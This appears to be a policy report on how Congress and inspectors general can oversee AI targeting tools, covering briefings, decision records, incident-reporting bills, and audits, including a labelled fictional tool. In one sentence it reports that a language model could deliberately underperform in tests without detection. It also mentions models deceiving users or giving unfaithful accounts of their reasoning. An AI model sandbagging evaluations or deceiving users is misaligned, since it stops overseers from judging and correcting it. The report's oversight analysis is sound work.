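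On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The cadets had done much better in practice rounds, so some of their advantage could have come from skill at recognizing aircraft. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences and estimated that, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

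This is encouraging, but students looking at still pictures are under much less pressure than staff choosing targets in a war. The experiment also did not include explanations, so it can't show whether they would have helped. The cadets did respond to claims about testing, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was supposedly still under way. The description made almost no difference to the public.

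Kahn and colleagues had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more reliable than the other one. The cadets were responding only to a sentence on a screen about its testing. A well-tested system does deserve more trust, but legislators could make the same mistake as the cadets if an official assures them that a system is "rigorously tested" and gives no results.

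Horowitz and Kahn found in an earlier study that people who knew a little about AI were especially likely to rely on it too much. A single briefing could leave a legislator in that position. But none of these studies tested legislators or inspectors, so how they respond to explanations is uncertain.

### Whether testing and clear responsibility are enough

Some people would rely on tests instead of explanations. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. On this view, a committee should ask for good evidence that a system works and the name of the person responsible for it, and leave the inner workings to engineers. This approach would also avoid the risk that a persuasive but false explanation makes members trust the system too much.

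For sensitive uses, Barez and colleagues think auditors must examine the reasoning behind an output as well as the output itself. Kuturin and colleagues argue that if a detector produces only a number, someone who wants to appeal has nothing specific to dispute. An inspector investigating a strike has a similar problem, because a recall of 95% does not show what went wrong in the other 5% of cases or whether it will happen again.

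For decisions about funding and fielding, the case for relying on tests is stronger, because tests measure what a committee cares about most and today's explanations are too unreliable to make up for missing test results. But testers can only test what they have thought of. A heat map or a model's written reasoning might give them the idea of checking trailers, and they could then confirm or reject that idea by counting. Explanations matter more after a serious mistake, when the command has to find the cause before it can tell whether a repair has worked. In both situations, overseers need to know who approved the system and who acted on its output.

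### Building a briefing

A briefing on the fictional Vehicle Finder should start with the decision before the committee and the counts from testing. The briefer could then play a few short clips and ask members to judge whether each vehicle is military before showing them what the tool flagged. People caught more of the apartment model's mistakes when they made their own estimates first. The exercise would also give members some idea of how hard the analysts' job is.

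The program office should draw most of the clips at random from both successes and mistakes, since a vendor's favorites would make the tool look better than it is. It should also include at least one unusual case, such as the farm truck that the tool marked as a rocket launcher, and point out what is unusual about it.

One explanation is probably enough if the office has tested it. The briefer can describe the trailer result in a few sentences. Before the briefer shows a heat map, the office should use the same method to make a second map from a scrambled copy of the model. If the two maps look alike, the office should remove the slide. The briefer should label any text that a language model wrote and should not present a model's account of its own reasoning as proof of anything.

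An engineer should give the briefing with an analyst who uses the tool and the official who approved it, because members will have questions about workload and responsibility that the engineer cannot answer. Committees may have few technical staff, so the office should send the full test results several days ahead.

The office can test the briefing on colleagues from outside the program by asking how many of the tool's next 100 flags they expect to be right. At the base rate estimated for the field, about 19 would be right before analysts check the flags. If most of the colleagues guess 95, the office should rewrite the briefing.

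Members do not need technical knowledge to ask useful questions:

- What is the worst mistake this system has made, and how did you find out about it?
- What would have to be different about this picture or document for the system to give another answer? Has anyone tried it?
- How many cases did you try, and who chose them?
- Does this explanation come from the system that makes the decision, or from a simplified copy of it?
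- Would this heat map look any different if the model had learned nothing?
- What information did the person who accepted this output have, apart from the output itself?
- What test result would make you stop using the system?
- Who approved this use, and who answers for it if the system is wrong?

A good answer will usually include a number, a date or a name. If officials say the system is too complex to explain, a member can return to the second question and ask them to change one thing and count what happens. A simple version of that test would probably take days rather than months for a tool like Vehicle Finder.

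## Recording decisions and reporting failures

A decision record stores the inputs, outputs, software version and human actions that an investigator can use to reconstruct one decision. Officials can test whether changing one detail in an image changes the system's output only if they have the original image and the software version that analyzed it. Without a decision record, an inquiry depends on what people remember, often months after a strike.

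### What to store

| Part of the record | What to store | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original video or documents, with their dates and sources | Whether the information was already wrong when the software received it |
| Version and settings | The exact model, its threshold, and any standing instructions to a language model | Whether an update or a changed setting caused the output |
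| Output | Every box, ranking or recommendation, with its confidence score | Whether the software or a person made the mistake |
| What the operator saw | The screen, including any warnings | Whether the operator could have noticed the problem |
| What the operator did | Each action, its time, and any other material the operator opened | Whether the review was more than a formality |
| Authority | The order, the rules of engagement, any legal advice, and the approver's name | Who was entitled to decide |
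| Outcome | The strike or cancellation, and any later damage assessment | Whether the decision was right |

The record has to contain the original input file. The image detector that Kuturin and colleagues studied reacted mostly to file formats, so a copy compressed to save space might have received a different score. If a system draws on a database, the record should also contain the entry as it stood on the day of the decision, because staff may correct it afterwards.

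An image model usually produces the same output when the same version is run on the same file with the same settings. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, because they choose words partly at random and may search documents that have since changed. Investigators can rerun a language model many times to see how often it gives the same answer, but they need the stored text to know what the officer read.

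The log can also differ from what the analyst saw. It may contain a confidence score of 0.52 for an object that the screen showed in the same red box as one that scored 0.98. The log should show when the video opened as well as when the analyst clicked, because an analyst who accepted a flag in two seconds may have been watching the truck for ten minutes.

Another office usually reports a strike's outcome, days or weeks later, so the AI tool's output and the strike file need a shared record number. Without one, a command could have complete logs and still be unable to tell Congress which outputs contributed to which strikes. The command should also keep rejected flags and a random sample of video in which the tool flagged nothing, or its archive will contain only the cases in which the tool and the analyst agreed.

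### Retention and tampering

Federal agencies may destroy official records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, but an approved schedule can still let them be destroyed too soon. If a targeting tool erased its logs after 90 days, its record of a decision on 28 February 2026, the day of the Minab strike, would have disappeared on 29 May. In October, a Pentagon official said the investigation of that strike was still ongoing.

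How long the command keeps a record should depend on what happened after the system produced the output. The command could keep anything that contributed to a strike for as long as it keeps the strike file, and delete most routine video after a few months. It should stop deleting related records as soon as it receives a complaint, a report of civilian harm or a letter from Congress. Limited storage rarely justifies losing these records. The fictional Vehicle Finder examines about 6,000 hours of video a month. At 2.25 gigabytes an hour, a month of video takes up 13.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, although backups and secure networks add to the cost.

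To detect tampering, engineers can give each record a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single word or pixel produces a different string. If each record also contains the fingerprint of the one before it, anyone who alters an old record must recalculate all the later ones to hide the change. An administrator with full control of the log could do that, so the program office should send the latest fingerprint every day to someone outside the office, such as the inspector general. Fingerprints can't show that a record was accurate when the system made it or that the system recorded every event.

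### Weapons and contractors

A munition that hits its target destroys its own memory, and it can transmit only a small part of the record before impact. For example, a hypothetical munition with a radio link of 250 kilobits per second would need more than six seconds to send one compressed picture of 200 kilobytes, and over two minutes to send twenty. An enemy may also jam the link.

Much of the record can be made before launch, including the software version, settings, permitted area and targets, and the name of whoever authorized the attack. During the flight, the munition can send the position, type and score of the target it selects, and a picture if there is time. A drone may be able to film the result. The record should state which parts are missing. Otherwise, an investigator who has only one picture might assume it shows everything the weapon detected.

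If a contractor runs a model on its own servers, it may hold the only copy of the logs showing what users asked and what the model answered. It may also retire an old version of the model, and then nobody can rerun it. An inspector general can subpoena the contractor's records, but a subpoena can't recover any the contractor has deleted.

The contract therefore needs to require the company to keep the logs for a fixed period, deliver copies in a usable format and preserve old versions of the model. A standard defense contract clause requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days, but it would not cover a bad target recommendation from software that had not been hacked. The contract should also cover what happens to the logs if the two sides have a dispute, as the Department and Anthropic did.

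### Proposed duties to keep records

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act would require covered systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association. The data are fairly easy to define, but the logic is harder because a trained model has no written rules to save. The closest equivalent is a saved copy of the model and its settings, which investigators can test. A vendor might instead offer a language model's account of its own reasoning, which may not describe how it reached the answer. Congress could prevent this by listing the model and its settings in the law as required records.

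The committee draft includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reported that the committee had adopted his measure. The text of Kelly's bill on GovInfo also requires records of "human operator actions" detailed enough for a review after an engagement. The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee draft mentions only records of data and logic. If the final act left out the operator's actions, the records might show that a system had proposed a building as a target but not whether anyone had looked at a picture of it before accepting the proposal.

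In the draft a subcommittee released in May, Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* has the opposite weakness. It expressly covers software for target development and for choosing munitions, which would include Maven. But it requires only "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" and lets the Department decide which records satisfy them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, nevertheless said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning would be a "big change".

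Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a stricter approval process in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Her bill treats any AI that supports lethal targeting as high-consequence, including tools that only combine intelligence or recommend targets. Before deployment, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system's logs and record retention were good enough for an investigation, though the bill sets no minimum retention period. The Department would also have to identify an accountable decision-maker or chain of decision-makers. The bill would cover the fictional Vehicle Finder even with forty users.

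### Questions about AI targeting in the Iran war

As of early December, the Department does not appear to have publicly answered the House Democrats' March letter about Maven and the school in Minab, though it may have replied privately.

That American missiles hit the school is an established fact, but the claims about AI's part in the strike are still unproven.

| Question | What is known or alleged | Record that would answer it |
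|---|---|---|
| Did Maven identify the school as a target? | Not publicly established. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. | The history of the target's entry in Maven, showing when it first appeared and who or what proposed it |
| Did a person verify the target? | Not publicly established. The chair of House Armed Services could not say whether a person always approved strikes. | The approval, with the name, the time and the material that the person opened |
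| Was the intelligence out of date? | Senator Kaine repeated an allegation that it was, and that an analyst had raised doubts as early as 2019. | The date of the last image, the last confirmation of the building's use, and the analyst's note with a list of its recipients |
| Did staff expect Maven to catch old intelligence? | Anonymous officials say that some did. | Training materials, alert settings, and any warnings on the operators' screens |

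These records could support very different accounts. Maven might have proposed the school from old data. A person might have added the building years earlier, and Maven might only have moved it up a list. Or Maven might have flagged the data as old, and someone might have dismissed the warning. The main failure would be different in each case and would need a different repair.

A committee should ask for the building's entry as staff saw it on 28 February and a list of everyone who had opened that entry before the strike. If officials reply that no such record exists, the committee can seek a law requiring one.

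### Four classes of incident in the House bill

Congress should hear about faults before they cause a disaster. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May draft would create a single program for reporting AI incidents across the Department. The bill the House passed in July includes such a program, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The details below come from the May draft, so readers should check them against any final act.

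An event would count as an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operated outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits, even without causing harm
- materially degraded performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test
- operated in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, which covers near misses

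The program would also collect reports of vulnerabilities, such as a paint pattern that hides a truck from the tool. The Department would have to require "prompt" reports of both, but the text does not specify a number of days.

Each of the four classes starts with something the AI system did, so together they could leave out some of the most important failures. Suppose a targeting tool accurately displays an old database entry that describes a school as a military building, and a strike follows. An official could argue that the software worked properly and that the database caused the harm. Congress could close this gap by adding events in which people relied on incorrect output from an AI system, whatever the source of the error.

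A designated official would decide whether each event needs a local, program-level or Department-wide response. For a Department-wide response, the Department would have to write a corrective action plan and check that any fixes in the plan were made before units continued to use the system. For a program-level response, the official would coordinate whatever seems appropriate, such as retesting the system or restricting its use. The text requires nothing specific for local responses.

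The rule for Department-wide cases could take a targeting tool out of service during a war, so commanders would have a strong reason to argue for a lower level. The text gives no criteria for choosing a level. A committee that received a report with hundreds of incidents and no Department-wide responses should ask how the official classified the ten worst incidents.

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. The Department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone", but it could presumably still punish an analyst for a mistake if it had other evidence, such as the logs. The protection would also cover only the person who makes the report, so if a second analyst reported a bad flag that the first had accepted, the text would not expressly protect the first.

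The defense committees would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031 giving the number of reports in each category, significant trends, corrective actions and recommendations. The main text would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex. The Secretary would not have to describe individual incidents, and the proposal sets no date within the year for the report. If one report arrived in early January 2028 and the next in late December 2029, Congress might not learn of an incident from mid-January 2028 for almost two years.

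### The Senate repository and the Gillibrand bill

The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could cover more than section 1501, because it might include failures and unintended behavior without a judgment about how much harm they could have caused. The Arms Control Association does not say that Congress could search the repository or receive notices from it. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4682*, a summary of Kelly's bill, describes a similar repository and a separate yearly report to Congress on autonomous weapons. The committee may not have kept that report in its draft.

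Under Gillibrand's bill, Congress would learn of problems much faster, but they would be different problems. The bill covers frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models that the Secretary designates as significant for national security. Companies that develop or provide these models would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, an attempt by a foreign adversary to gain access, a compromise of the supply chain, or tampering with training data or safeguards. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by the model, such as deceiving its users or acting without authorization.

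The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees, so Congress could learn of a theft within ten days of the company discovering it, and of worrying behavior within fourteen. The Secretary would also have to report incidents that the Department discovered itself. However, worrying behavior counts only if nobody had already disclosed it to the Department, so a company might reduce the number of notices by describing every conceivable fault in advance.

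An ordinary false alarm would probably not have to be reported, even if it nearly caused a strike. Larkfield Analytics, the fictional maker of Vehicle Finder, would not have to report anything unless the Secretary designated its model a frontier model.

| | House section 1501 | Senate repository | Gillibrand bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Harm, breaches of limits, degraded performance and near misses | Failures, unintended behavior and near misses | Security breaches and worrying behavior of frontier models |
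| First report due | "Promptly" | Not stated in the public summaries | Within 72 hours or seven days |
| What Congress receives | Counts, trends, corrective actions and recommendations | Uncertain | A notice of each incident, with updates |
| When Congress receives it | Once a year, 2027 to 2031 | Uncertain | Within seven days of the Department learning of it |
| Recipients | All four defense committees | Uncertain | The two armed services committees |

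Congress could combine them by requiring a notice within seven days for the most serious incidents under section 1501 and leaving the rest for the yearly report. None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December.

### Lessons from aviation

Section 1501 would require the Department to draw on established safety reporting programs, the best known of which is in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

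The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

A pilot who breaks a rule by accident can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA within ten days, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Section 1501 also emphasizes non-punitive reporting, but its reports would go to an official of the Department that employs, promotes and disciplines the people who make them. An analyst might reasonably trust NASA more than that official. The Department could reduce this problem by letting an outside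 body receive the reports and remove the names.

Some people would object that protecting those who make mistakes weakens accountability, particularly when civilians die. The US armed services already deal with this problem after aircraft crashes by running two separate investigations. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality in order to find the cause, while the other investigation gathers evidence that commanders and courts may use. The Department could investigate a serious AI incident in the same way.

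NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's first years and, more recently, roughly 8,000. Over the same decades, fatal accidents on US airlines became much rarer. Some of the growth in reports came from more flights and easier online forms, but the comparison shows that a rising count does not by itself mean safety is getting worse.

Suppose a command has 200 near misses in the first year and staff report 10% of them, or 20. In the second year it has 120, but staff trust the program more and report half, or 60. Reports have tripled while near misses have fallen by 40%. A committee that criticized the command for the increase would teach the command's staff to stop reporting.

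A rising count of reported near misses can mean that a system is getting worse or that staff are reporting a larger share of them, so the committee needs a way to tell which. Auditors could look for near misses in a random sample of decision records and check how many of them staff had reported. If they found 12 and staff had reported 6, the reporting rate would be about 50%, and a total of 60 reports would suggest about 120 near misses. This estimate would be rough because it relies on only 12 cases. The committee should also ask how many hours each unit used the system and which units reported nothing, since a unit that used it heavily and reported nothing may have had near misses that it didn't report.

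### A near miss with Vehicle Finder 3.3

In this fictional case, version 3.3 of Vehicle Finder marks a column of six farm trucks as military vehicles at 06:12 on 14 September 2027. The scores range from 0.74 to 0.91, all above the threshold of 0.70. The first analyst accepts all six boxes with one click, nine seconds after they appear, and staff begin planning a strike. A second analyst must check any box the staff want to use. She plays the earlier footage, sees people loading grain onto the trucks, and rejects all six boxes at 06:31. The staff drop the target.

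Under the House text, this event fits the fourth class, because a hurried second analyst could foreseeably have accepted the trucks too. It does not belong in the first class, because it caused no harm. It does not clearly belong in the second, because the command had approved the tool for finding vehicles and the required second check took place.

The program office does not yet have the evidence it needs to decide whether to report the third class, degraded reliability. Because the decision record includes the original video and the version number, engineers can run both versions on the same clip. Version 3.2 marks one of the six trucks and version 3.3 marks all six. This suggests that the update made the tool worse, but six trucks in one column amount to little more than one trial, so the office should run both versions on a few hundred stored clips of farm traffic. If version 3.3 raises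 many more false alarms, the office should also report degraded reliability.

A program-level response seems right, because every unit with version 3.3 could have the same problem. If other tools in the Department used the same model, the official should consider a Department-wide response. The notice could read as follows.

**Initial notice of an AI incident: Vehicle Finder 3.3 (fictional), 16 September 2027**

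*On 14 September, Vehicle Finder 3.3 wrongly marked six farm trucks as military vehicles. One analyst accepted all six. A second analyst rejected them 19 minutes after the tool had marked them. No strike followed and nobody was hurt.*

*We classify this as a near miss because a strike on civilians could have followed if the second check had failed. We recommend a program-level response.*

*The first analyst accepted the six boxes with one click after nine seconds. On the same video, the previous version marks only one of the trucks. We do not know why version 3.3 marks all six or how often it makes this mistake.*

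*On 15 September, we returned all users to version 3.2 and removed the button that accepts several boxes at once. We have saved the video, both versions of the software, the logs and the screen recordings. Larkfield Analytics has agreed in writing to preserve its own logs.*

*This is our second near miss involving farm trucks since December 2026. We will send test results by 15 October. The classified annex gives the location and the strike planners' records.*

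The responsible official should sign the notice, which does not need to name the analysts. The office should not add that "safeguards worked as intended", because the first of the two human checks failed.

None of the three proposals would clearly require the Department to send this notice to Congress. Under section 1501, the event might appear only as one more near miss in the yearly total. The program office should send the notice to the defense committees anyway, because they could not learn from a total that farm trucks were involved both times.

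## How inspectors general examine military AI

Program offices write status reports and incident notices about their own work. An inspector general can check these against the underlying records, usually in an audit or an evaluation. Audits and evaluations follow different professional standards but proceed in much the same way. The Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General publishes both, under the name DoD OIG or, since the Department took the second name Department of War in September 2025, DoW OIG. Its public findings on AI concern policies, responsibilities and data controls, and none appears to come from testing a model.

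### From announcement to follow-up

An evaluation begins with a memorandum to the heads of the offices the inspectors intend to examine. The memorandum that opens DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) is typical. In it, the inspectors state the objective, the professional standards they will follow and the places they will visit, and cite their legal right of access to people and records. They also ask for two contacts within five days, one who knows the subject well and one who is a general, an admiral or a senior civilian executive and can deal with the inspector general's own leaders. The inspectors can then request documents and arrange interviews through these contacts.

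The later stages of an evaluation are easiest to follow in DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which examined the office that has led the Department's AI work since 2022. The inspectors planned to assess how the office developed strategy and policy and how it bought and developed AI products. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that they would not give a date for the results or release findings early.

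These memoranda normally allow inspectors to revise the objective, and these inspectors did. They decided that strategy and policy needed all their attention, and left AI products for a possible future evaluation. This cut the part of the plan most likely to lead them to working AI systems, although the final report's full title still includes "Acquisition Process". An overseer should therefore compare the objective in a final report with the one in the announcement.

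The inspectors interviewed officials from four offices and read memoranda, draft policies, letters and meeting papers. They found that a directive defining the AI office's role, due by 1 June 2022, was still a draft two years later, as was the plan for carrying out the AI strategy. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to four organizations that had merged into the AI office, and the new drafts would replace or absorb only six of them. Officials from the AI office and the office of the Department's Chief Information Officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" included and worried that their responsibilities might overlap.

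Inspectors send a draft to the officials concerned and include the officials' written comments in the final report. The AI office replied in September 2024 without agreeing or disagreeing with the recommendations. It denied that the lack of a formal plan had weakened its control of the strategy, and wanted the report to blame the Department's "siloed structure" for uneven use of AI. The inspectors refused because they had no evidence for that explanation. Reading the comments as well as the findings helps overseers see which facts the two sides still dispute.

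Each recommendation in the final report is "unresolved" if officials have not agreed to do anything adequate about it, "resolved" if they have agreed to it or proposed suitable action, and "closed" once the inspectors have verified that action. A committee could easily misread "resolved" as meaning that the problem is fixed, when it may still be there.

The inspector general closed one of its two recommendations to the AI office after the office supplied a plan for the strategy. The other, on the overdue directive, was resolved but open. An official from the inspector general's office told Federal News Network that the directive was "expected shortly". In June 2026, 19 months after the report, DoW OIG announced a follow-up on open AI recommendations from five earlier reports, including this one, which suggests that the directive was still unfinished or that nobody had verified it. Two of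 the other reports are classified and two concern quantum technology. The follow-up will determine whether officials carried out the recommendations, but it will not show whether any AI system works.

### Why the criteria matter most

Inspectors need criteria, meaning rules or standards to compare with what they find. A full audit finding states the criterion, the condition the auditors found, its cause and its effect. Without a criterion, auditors can describe a practice that worries them but cannot call it a violation.

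DoW OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) measured the repository's connections to other systems against detailed security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The repository, known as Advana, collects data from 437 of the Department's systems and offers AI tools for analyzing the data. Staff use it for decisions on matters such as munitions stocks. The auditors left out 50 financial systems, which accounting firms already check.

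The standards require a written agreement before two systems connect, and 78 of the 387 remaining systems had none. Of 29 users with special privileges, such as changing how data enters Advana, 26 had forms that did not support their access. Some forms lacked signatures, and 14 listed expiry dates for contractors' access that had already passed, one of them in May 2019. The AI office, which runs Advana, had no general checks that incoming data were complete and valid, and did not automatically tell the owners of source systems when a transfer failed.

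The auditors tested Advana against 20 controls and rated 15 effective. Ten of the 20 only require an organization to have policies and procedures on some subject, and Advana passed all ten. It failed five of the other ten. Rules for AI are likely to produce the same pattern, because an office can write a policy on human review much more easily than it can make sure the review happens.

Officials mainly argued that they had not thought these controls were required for every source system, but the auditors pointed to a Department instruction that allows no exceptions. Officials also blamed staff shortages. In the written response, the Deputy Under Secretary for Research and Engineering agreed with seven of the 12 recommendations and disagreed with four. The answer to the remaining one is hidden in the public version. The auditors accepted only two of the answers, because several of the others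 expressed agreement without promising the action they wanted. For example, the Deputy Under Secretary agreed to review privileged users but replied that monthly reviews already took place, even though most of the forms were deficient.

The audit did not examine whether the data in the source systems or Advana's outputs were correct. Even a connection with perfect controls could deliver an outdated record of a building. MeriTalk reports that the Department of War has since been separating Advana's financial functions from a new War Data Platform. The Department later announced that the platform had received a clean opinion from an independent examination, but that examination covered controls over financial reporting. Officials should therefore not present it to a committee as a response to the audit's criticisms of non-financial data.

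The clearest criterion for an inspector general to apply is a duty with a deadline. Outside the military, the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) found that neither the FBI nor an intelligence office at the Drug Enforcement Administration had completed a report to Congress on AI due on 21 June 2023. An inspector can establish that without understanding how neural networks work. The Department of Defense's Responsible AI Toolkit is a much weaker criterion because its use is voluntary. It helps developers compare a project with the Department's ethical principles, but a program that ignores it has not broken a rule.

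Inspectors can still recommend a rule where none exists. An earlier audit of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the AI office's predecessor, recommended a standard definition of AI, a central repository of projects and a guide to classifying them, according to StratML, a site that republishes government plans. The headline of PubKGroup's *JAIC Has More Work To Do in Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards* indicates that the same audit called on military organizations and contractors to put security controls around AI. In another audit, of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team that is now part of the AI office, DoD OIG recommended formal reviews after each project and a program to manage records, which future inspectors will depend on.

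### Evaluations of intelligence agencies

The evaluations closest to the operational use of AI are classified. One concerned the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and analyzes foreign communications. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) announced the evaluation in August 2020. Inside Defense reported that the office ended it in July 2021 and restarted it a month later with the NSA's inspector general.

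The stated objective of DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was to assess whether the agency was bringing AI into signals intelligence in accordance with guidance from the Department and the intelligence agencies. The inspectors issued the report in October 2022, 26 months after the first announcement. The report's web page gives no findings but refers readers to a copy in the Freedom of Information Act reading room.

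Congress required another audit of AI at the NSA in the fiscal 2023 intelligence authorization act. Congress asked whether the agency was developing and adopting AI in a timely way and in line with certain principles, whether it had carried out the law's AI provisions, and what was slowing adoption. NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) states only that the agency could strengthen its governance and oversight of AI, and that the agency accepted the audit's recommendations. Congress did not directly ask how often the agency's AI was wrong. Legislators who want an inspector general to measure errors should put that question in the law.

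Another classified evaluation covers Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. The inspectors general of the Department and the agency opened it on their own initiative to assess how the agency was integrating Maven into its operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*. They issued the report on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike on the school in Minab. DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* contains a single recommendation, which is open and whose text is classified.

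The public record does not show whether the inspectors tested Maven's accuracy. They were examining one agency's use of Maven, so their report may contain little about how Central Command chose targets. The defense and intelligence committees should still ask to read it, along with any reply from the agency. They could start by asking whether the inspectors ran the software themselves or relied on officials' accounts of it.

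### Southern Command's targeting

DoW OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026), which began in May, has one announced objective, to determine whether the military followed its six-phase targeting process in the command's area. The phases run from the commander's intent through target development, analysis, decision and execution to assessment. The objective does not mention AI, although some readers might assume the evaluation covers it.

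The inspector general's office told Bloomberg News that the evaluation concerns vessels targeted in Operation Southern Spear (*Defense Watchdog Will Probe US Attacks on Boats in the Caribbean*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). By May, the operation's attacks on boats that the military accused of smuggling drugs had killed nearly 200 people. The evaluation will not examine whether the attacks were legal (Associated Press in Newsday, 2026).

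The announcement does not mention AI. Inspectors can revise an evaluation's objective, and they might come across software if it helped to develop a target, but that is speculation. Only a final report that describes an AI system would justify citing this evaluation as oversight of one.

### What testing a model would take

The AI office evaluation and the Advana audit covered important issues, since an office with unclear duties may leave a model unmonitored, and bad data can cause a good model to make mistakes. But an office could fix every problem in both reports without reducing the number of mistakes its models make.

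To measure those mistakes, inspectors would first need to run the same version of the system that units use, with the same settings. An isolated copy is best, so that a test does not put false targets on an analyst's screen. Inspectors can count errors without seeing the model's weights, but they need the weights for some checks, such as making a heat map from a scrambled copy of the model. For a language model on a company's servers, they also need the standing instructions and the documents the model can search, because testing the model alone would not show how the whole system behaves.

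Inspectors would also need test data that the maker has never seen, with correct answers from people who have not seen the system's output. The Department's testing manual already requires such data, so inspectors may be able to borrow them. Otherwise they can build a test around a particular concern. For example, staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike. Inspectors could put 100 database entries of known age, half of them years out of date, into an isolated copy of the system and count how many of the old entries produced a warning. If the system warned about only 10 of the 50, the staff's expectation was wrong.

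Inspectors need technical skill and security clearances, and few people have both. The inspector general could borrow specialists from the test office or a military laboratory, provided they had not worked on the system. The maker's engineers can explain how to operate the system but should not choose the test cases. Inspectors should also include replays of real tasks that do not look like a test, because OpenAI found that a recent language model, GPT-6 Astra, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

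Contractors may be the hardest part of examining military AI. An inspector general can subpoena a company's documents and data, but it is less clear that a subpoena could make the company keep an old model running or let inspectors test it on 10,000 images. The contract should require the company to do both for every version the Department uses, and should allow inspectors to report the results to Congress. A program office that asks for these terms after signing may have to pay for them.

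One objection is that a second team would duplicate the work of the test office, which already tests weapons. Inspectors therefore have good reason to start with existing tests, rerunning a sample and checking how officials chose and scored the cases. The objection is weaker for a small program that the test office has never reviewed. Inspectors would also still need a criterion for judging the results. They could report that only 19% of a tool's flags were right, but they could call this a breach only if the contract, an order or a testing requirement set a higher figure.

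### An audit plan for Vehicle Finder

Vehicle Finder and all the results below are fictional. The inspector general decides to check three claims from the status report of 1 February 2027 and its attached test results, starting from 9 November 2026, the day version 3.2 entered use.

| Claim | Criterion | Evidence | What would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second analyst checks any box that staff want to use in planning a strike | The command's signed order | Every strike file that cites the tool, matched with the logs and shift rosters | A file with no second check, or with both checks by the same person |
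| The tool finds 95% of military vehicles in daylight video | The contract's performance requirement | A rerun of the original test, and a new test on video that Larkfield has never seen | A result clearly below 95% |
| There was one near miss | The command's order on reporting incidents | Decision records, support requests, and private interviews with analysts | An unreported event that could have led to a harmful strike |

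The auditors should read the query commands and watch officials extract the records to make sure that nothing relevant is missing, as the Advana auditors did. If the auditors simply ask the program office for a set of records, it might leave out the awkward ones, even by accident. The auditors should also trace some strike files back to the tool's records, in case a strike relied on a box that is missing from the log.

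The tool does not yet save its version number with every box, an omission the inspector general criticized in September 2026. The auditors therefore have to use installation logs to confirm that every analyst had version 3.2 from 9 November.

Suppose the tool examined 100,000 vehicles in this period and flagged 2,465, of which analysts accepted 650 and rejected 1,815. In this example, auditors divide the records into four groups and sample at random within each, but check every accepted flag that staff used in planning a strike. Reviewers then judge each vehicle from the original video without seeing the tool's output or the analyst's decision. The Advana auditors instead chose three systems for closer study partly by how heavily people used them, which is a sensible way to look for problems but cannot show how common those problems are.

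| Group | Records | Number checked | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and used in planning a strike | 50 | 50 | 2 civilian vehicles |
| Accepted but not used | 600 | 150 | 48 civilian vehicles |
| Rejected | 1,815 | 200 | 3 military vehicles |
| Not flagged | 97,535 | 400 | None |

If the auditors had not checked rejected flags, they would not have learned that analysts sometimes dismiss real military vehicles. Three mistakes in the 200 they checked suggest about 27 among all 1,815 rejected flags, although the true number could be between about 6 and 78.

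The auditors found 53 wrong decisions in the 400 flags they checked, or 13%. This overstates the analysts' error rate, because accepted flags make up half of the sample but only about a quarter of all flags. Scaling the mistakes in each of the three groups up to the group's full size gives 2, 192 and 27, a total of 221 in 2,465 flags, or 9%.

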